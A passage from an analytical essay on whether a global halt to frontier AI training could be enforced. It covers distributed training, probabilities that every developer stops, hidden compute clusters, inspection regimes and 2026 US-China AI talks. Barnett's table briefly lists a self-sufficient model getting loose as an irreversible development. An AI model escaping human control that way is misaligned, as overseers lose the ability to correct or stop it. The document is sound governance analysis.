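The sites then continue from the shared copy. They communicate once every H steps instead of every step, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* divides the model into 24 pieces and sends one per step while training continues, to avoid a single large transfer at the end of each round.

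*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) estimates that training across eight data centers would need 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth with its method and 198 with the conventional one. Douillard's team also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have. On standard tests, models trained with the new method scored 64.1% on average, compared with 64.4% for conventionally trained models.

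Two other results are relevant to relocation. The method works with a mixture of older and newer chips, and it can add sites partway through a run and drop them later. In one test on a small model, the researchers quadrupled the number of sites for part of the run, which cut training time by 38%, compared with 20% for the conventional method. The new method might have suited SpaceX, which had trouble linking the mismatched chips of Colossus 1 to its other data centers.

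Large data centers could buy the connections this method needs at frontier scale. If a model has one trillion weights and a step takes 20 seconds, sending a twenty-fourth of the weights at each step requires about 33 gigabits per second, far more than home internet can provide. It is much less certain that the models would turn out as well as with ordinary training. The paper's comparisons stop at 9 billion weights, while open models reached a trillion in 2025 and Meta's unreleased Behemoth had almost two trillion. The researchers found that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow, but trillion-weight models are about a hundred times larger than the largest they compared.

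Volunteers have also trained models with strangers over the internet. *Agora* (Pluralis Research, 2026) reports a 40-day run on 330 machines, most of them with consumer GPUs, whose owners could join and leave as they liked. Each machine held only one part of the model, so no participant ever had all the weights. *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) reports that about 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained a larger model, Covenant-72B, and that software running on a blockchain scored their contributions and chose which ones to use. This is the closest AI training has come to cryptocurrency mining, with many small owners and no company in charge that a government could contact.

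A conventional training run gives an idea of the scale. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced an open model that uses 23 billion of its 535 billion weights for each fragment of text. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that training takes about three months on 11 GB200 racks.

| Model | Weights | Hardware | Operations | Size of a 10^27 run in comparison |
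|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 330 machines over the internet | 2.6 × 10^22 | 39,000 times larger |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | About 160 chips over the internet | Under 2.3 × 10^24 | At least 440 times larger |
| Marin | 535 billion | 11 linked racks | 2.7 × 10^24 | 370 times larger |

The figure for Pluralis-8B uses the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each of the 500 billion fragments of text it processed. The figure for Covenant-72B is an upper limit that assumes all the chips ran continuously for six months at 40% of their rated speed.

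Marin's racks weigh about 15 tonnes and would fit in one cargo plane, yet they do more computing than either group of volunteers did. Clark says Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is outdated for 2026. To match a frontier developer, the volunteers would need hundreds of times more chips, and people who own thousands of chips can already rent them out at a good price.

Distributed training is therefore more useful to a large company with several data centers than to a crowd of volunteers. If the company split a run on 100,000 chips among eight sites, each site would still need about 20 MW, which is large enough for satellites to find. The company could put the sites in different countries, so a government that closed the ones on its own territory would slow the run without stopping it. No developer is known to have trained a frontier model across borders this way, but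 the technical reasons for thinking it impossible are weaker than they were before 2026.

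## How complete a stop has to be

Mining bans usually aim to lower a total, such as the electricity miners use, so closing some mines is a partial success. A halt to AI training may instead aim to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model, and a single developer who continues can defeat that aim.

### Totals and survivors

If a ban closes a share c of an industry and a share L of the effect leaks away, then

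lasting reduction = c × (1 − L)

If a country closes 80% of its mines and loses 31% of the effect to leakage, the figure estimated for China's ban, worldwide electricity use falls by 55% (0.8 × 0.69) of what the country's mines used before. Officials can start with the biggest mines and stop searching for the rest when the search costs more than it saves.

Now suppose that five AI developers could each train a dangerous model, and that governments have a 90% chance of stopping each one. If the five outcomes are independent, then

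P(all five stop) = 0.9^5 ≈ 0.59

Suppose governments have a 90% chance of stopping each of five developers from training a frontier model, and the outcomes are independent. On average 90% of the developers stop, which an energy planner would consider an excellent result, but there is a 41% chance that at least one trains the model. To have a 90% chance of stopping all five, governments would need a 98% chance with each.

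| Developers able to train the model | Chance that all stop, if each stops with probability 0.9 | Chance that all stop, if each stops with probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 98% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |

A high average chance of stopping can also hide one developer who might not stop. If four developers are certain to stop and the fifth has a 50% chance, the average is 90%, but the chance that all five stop is only 50%. Governments would do best to concentrate on the developer who is hardest to stop, whereas an energy planner can leave the mines that are hardest to shut down until last.

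The halt then has to last. If each of the five has a 2% chance per year of secretly resuming, the chance that none has resumed after ten years is 0.98^50, or 36%.

Barnett points out that even if governments tracked nearly all chips, enough could remain untracked to undermine a halt. If inspectors found 99% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted, they would still miss about 200,000. An owner who gathered those in one place could finish a training run of 10^27 operations in about ten weeks.

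### When the outcomes depend on one another

The 59% chance of stopping all five developers assumes that stopping one has no effect on the chance of stopping another, which is unlikely. If each has a 90% chance of being stopped, the true figure could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. It is 90% if one event decides all five cases, such as a treaty that either holds or collapses, and 50% if at most one developer can escape, because the five 10% chances of failure then add up.

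Some connections between developers make a halt easier. If three developers answered to Washington and two to Beijing, and each group had a 90% chance of stopping together, the chance that all five stopped would be 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Developers also depend on the same suppliers. Only a few companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, can make advanced AI chips, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used for high-end chips. According to the supplement, copying this supply chain would probably take even an advanced country more than a decade. Governments that controlled it could cut off every developer's supply of new chips at once, but developers would still have their existing chips.

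Other connections make a halt harder. A developer that stops loses customers and engineers to its competitors, which gives those competitors more reason to continue. If the United States had a 90% chance of stopping its own developers, but China had only a 30% chance of following a one-sided American stop, the chance that both would stop would be 27%.

### What an incomplete halt achieves

People who want a halt can reasonably reply that delay is worth something even if some people evade it. The supplement says of research bans that "we should not let the perfect be the enemy of the good". Researchers who defied a ban would have to work illegally, without normal funding or most of their colleagues, so AI methods would at least improve more slowly.

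The time an incomplete halt gains depends on which developers are left. If governments stop the leading developer and the best remaining one is eight months behind, the dangerous model arrives about eight months later, or a little sooner if the remaining developer picks up the leader's staff and customers. If they stop four of five developers but not the leader, they gain no time. An incomplete halt can also backfire if only the careful developers obey, because a less careful developer would then build the first dangerous model.

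A government may also want to stop only one particular run, perhaps because the developer's security is poor or because tests on a checkpoint revealed alarming behavior. The number of other developers then doesn't matter, and the chance of success in the example is 90%. This aim makes sense when the danger comes from a fault in that run. If the danger comes from how capable the finished model would be, another developer will probably train a similarly capable one, so the government has to stop every developer.

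### How a halt gets harder with time

Governments might decide they want a halt only after they have lost the ability to impose one. Barnett lists 15 developments that could cause this and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He considers how they could defeat a plan in which states forbid training above a compute threshold, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would weaken the threshold. Under this plan, states could check on one another.

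| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Chip owners defeat the monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; nobody deters or punishes violations |
| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new ones; training across distant sites improves; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; the balance of power between states changes |
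| Almost impossible to reverse | Training methods keep getting more efficient; new approaches, or running models for longer, make less training go further; somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model; somebody releases one; a model that can survive without human help gets loose |

Everything in the last row concerns knowledge or files, which people can copy, and nobody can verify that every copy is gone. Several of the developments also lead to others. For example, if research restrictions fail, training becomes more efficient and smaller groups of chips become dangerous. Governments then have to inspect more sites, including sensitive military ones, and states become more likely to refuse inspection.

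The measures Barnett proposes for now fall well short of a halt. He wants governments to find out where the chips are, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing from large data centers instead of buying chips. He also wants chipmaking to stay concentrated in a few places.

A hidden AI cluster of fixed size gets more dangerous every year, because better methods let its owner train models that used to need a much larger site. A mining ban doesn't get harder in this way. When miners around the world get better machines, Bitcoin's software makes mining harder, so a hidden mine that never upgrades earns less and less.

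### How soon a hidden cluster could catch up

Suppose every known developer stops, and somebody has a hidden cluster with 1% of the computing capacity that produced the best model. The owner can match that model in the same training time once better methods have cut the computation it needs by a factor of 100. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then

years to wait = ln(100) ÷ ln(r)

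That is about 4.2 years if r is 3, and 1.1 years if r is 60, the slowest and fastest rates Barnett cites. The example is plausible, since 1% of the largest campuses is roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the size at which satellites start to miss sites.

Forcing the hidden cluster to be one-tenth as large would add only 2.1 years to the wait at the slow rate and seven months at the fast one. The owner can also save time by starting early and training for longer. If the original run took three months and r is 3, the fastest plan is to start after three years and train for eleven months, which would have the model ready after 3.9 years instead of 4.4.

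These figures assume that research continues at its old pace. Barnett thinks governments would have to restrict some of it for a halt to last more than a few months. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that making such research illegal would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the guess speculative. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the wait would be 42 years at the slow rate and 11 at the fast one. But progress would probably slow less, because the remaining researchers would try the most promising ideas first. If it slowed to a third of its old pace, the wait would be about 13 years at the slow rate and 3.4 at the fast one.

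How well governments could enforce these restrictions is unclear. Scher cites an earlier study by Barnett, a colleague, which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to come up with about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to find out which are worth using. Also, probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview. Interviews would help much less if AI models did the research, because a hidden data center could then run as many copies as its chips allowed.

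### Stopping alone

China lost little it valued when its cryptocurrency miners left, and the mines that opened in Texas did not threaten it. A government that stops its own AI developers, however, has to worry that a rival will use the time to get ahead in weapons, cyberattacks or economic growth.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think the United States could halt alone for a short time if it had a large lead over China. It could use the lead to negotiate, and the sacrifice would show other governments that it took the danger seriously. They don't expect a one-sided halt to last, because other countries would eventually catch up. If the lead is small, they think China would have to join the halt from the start.

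The size of the lead is hard to measure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Chinese developers also use foreign chips, so they could be less far behind in models than China is in chips.

In September, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies also made new commitments on a proposed slowdown, the subject of the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). But Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would support only a verifiable global freeze that included China. He warned against an American delay that other countries didn't share. This condition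 is hard to meet, which suits Anthropic because it earns money from new models. Still, Barnett, whose institute campaigns for a halt, also concludes that lasting restraint requires states to verify what their rivals are doing.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, puts it in terms of confidence: restraint is rational only if each side is sufficiently sure that the other is also constrained. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a government values a joint stop at 10, a race at 3, continuing while its rival stops at 8, and stopping while its rival continues at 0. If q is its confidence that the rival has stopped, it does better to stop when

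10q > 8q + 3(1 − q)

which is true when q is above 60%. Inspections can raise q. But if the government values getting ahead alone at 12 instead of 8, it does better to continue however sure it is that its rival has stopped. Inspections then help only if cheating brings a penalty, or if leaders come to think that winning the race would be dangerous for them too. The supplement puts its hope in fear of that kind, and expects few secret projects from governments that believe superintelligence would kill their own leaders.

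Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so to get a mutual deal, the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development. Such a threat would make racing less attractive to Beijing, but it could also convince Chinese leaders that Washington wanted to win the race rather than end it. The threat will weaken as China learns to make better chips.

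### Proposals for mutual inspection

Barnett's main precedent is the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He doubts that today's leaders would agree to anything similar for AI, but thinks they might if they saw it as the only way to avoid a race to catastrophe. If governments didn't trust the monitoring equipment, they could switch off their chips and let the rival's inspectors confirm that they were off. That would be very expensive, because it would stop the chips from running existing models as well as training new ones.

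In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose building limits into the hardware, including a cap on how many operations a group of chips can perform. They would add a global registry of chips, identity checks on buyers, and controls on production and exports. They acknowledge that some of the hardware isn't ready. Under their proposal, experts would revise the compute threshold as training becomes more efficient. By the estimates Barnett cites, a ceiling of 10^27 operations would have to fall within a year to about 3.3 × 10^26 to keep pace with the slow rate of efficiency gains, or 1.7 × 10^25 with the fast one.

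Scher lists 28 measures that could help verify limits on research, many of them borrowed from other fields. The US government has stationed inspectors full-time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, although no country has used that right. For known companies, Scher favors automated checks of their code and of what people ask their models to do. He considers secret data centers the hardest problem, and thinks whistleblowers and spies would be the best way to find hidden projects. The US securities regulator already pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010.

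### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI under their trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They also discussed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

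Later that week, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for such incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term for the technology, "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

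The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). They also discussed superintelligence but did not agree on a definition. Bessent said both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that would work. The same week, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips, and Bessent said American labs needed to keep their lead.

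None of the terms reported so far limits training, sets a compute threshold or lets either country inspect the other's data centers. The dialogue could still help lead to an agreement that does. Barnett recommends that the two governments begin by telling each other where their major AI data centers are and how capable their unreleased models are. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reports that they still have to settle tariff cuts and a trade truce.
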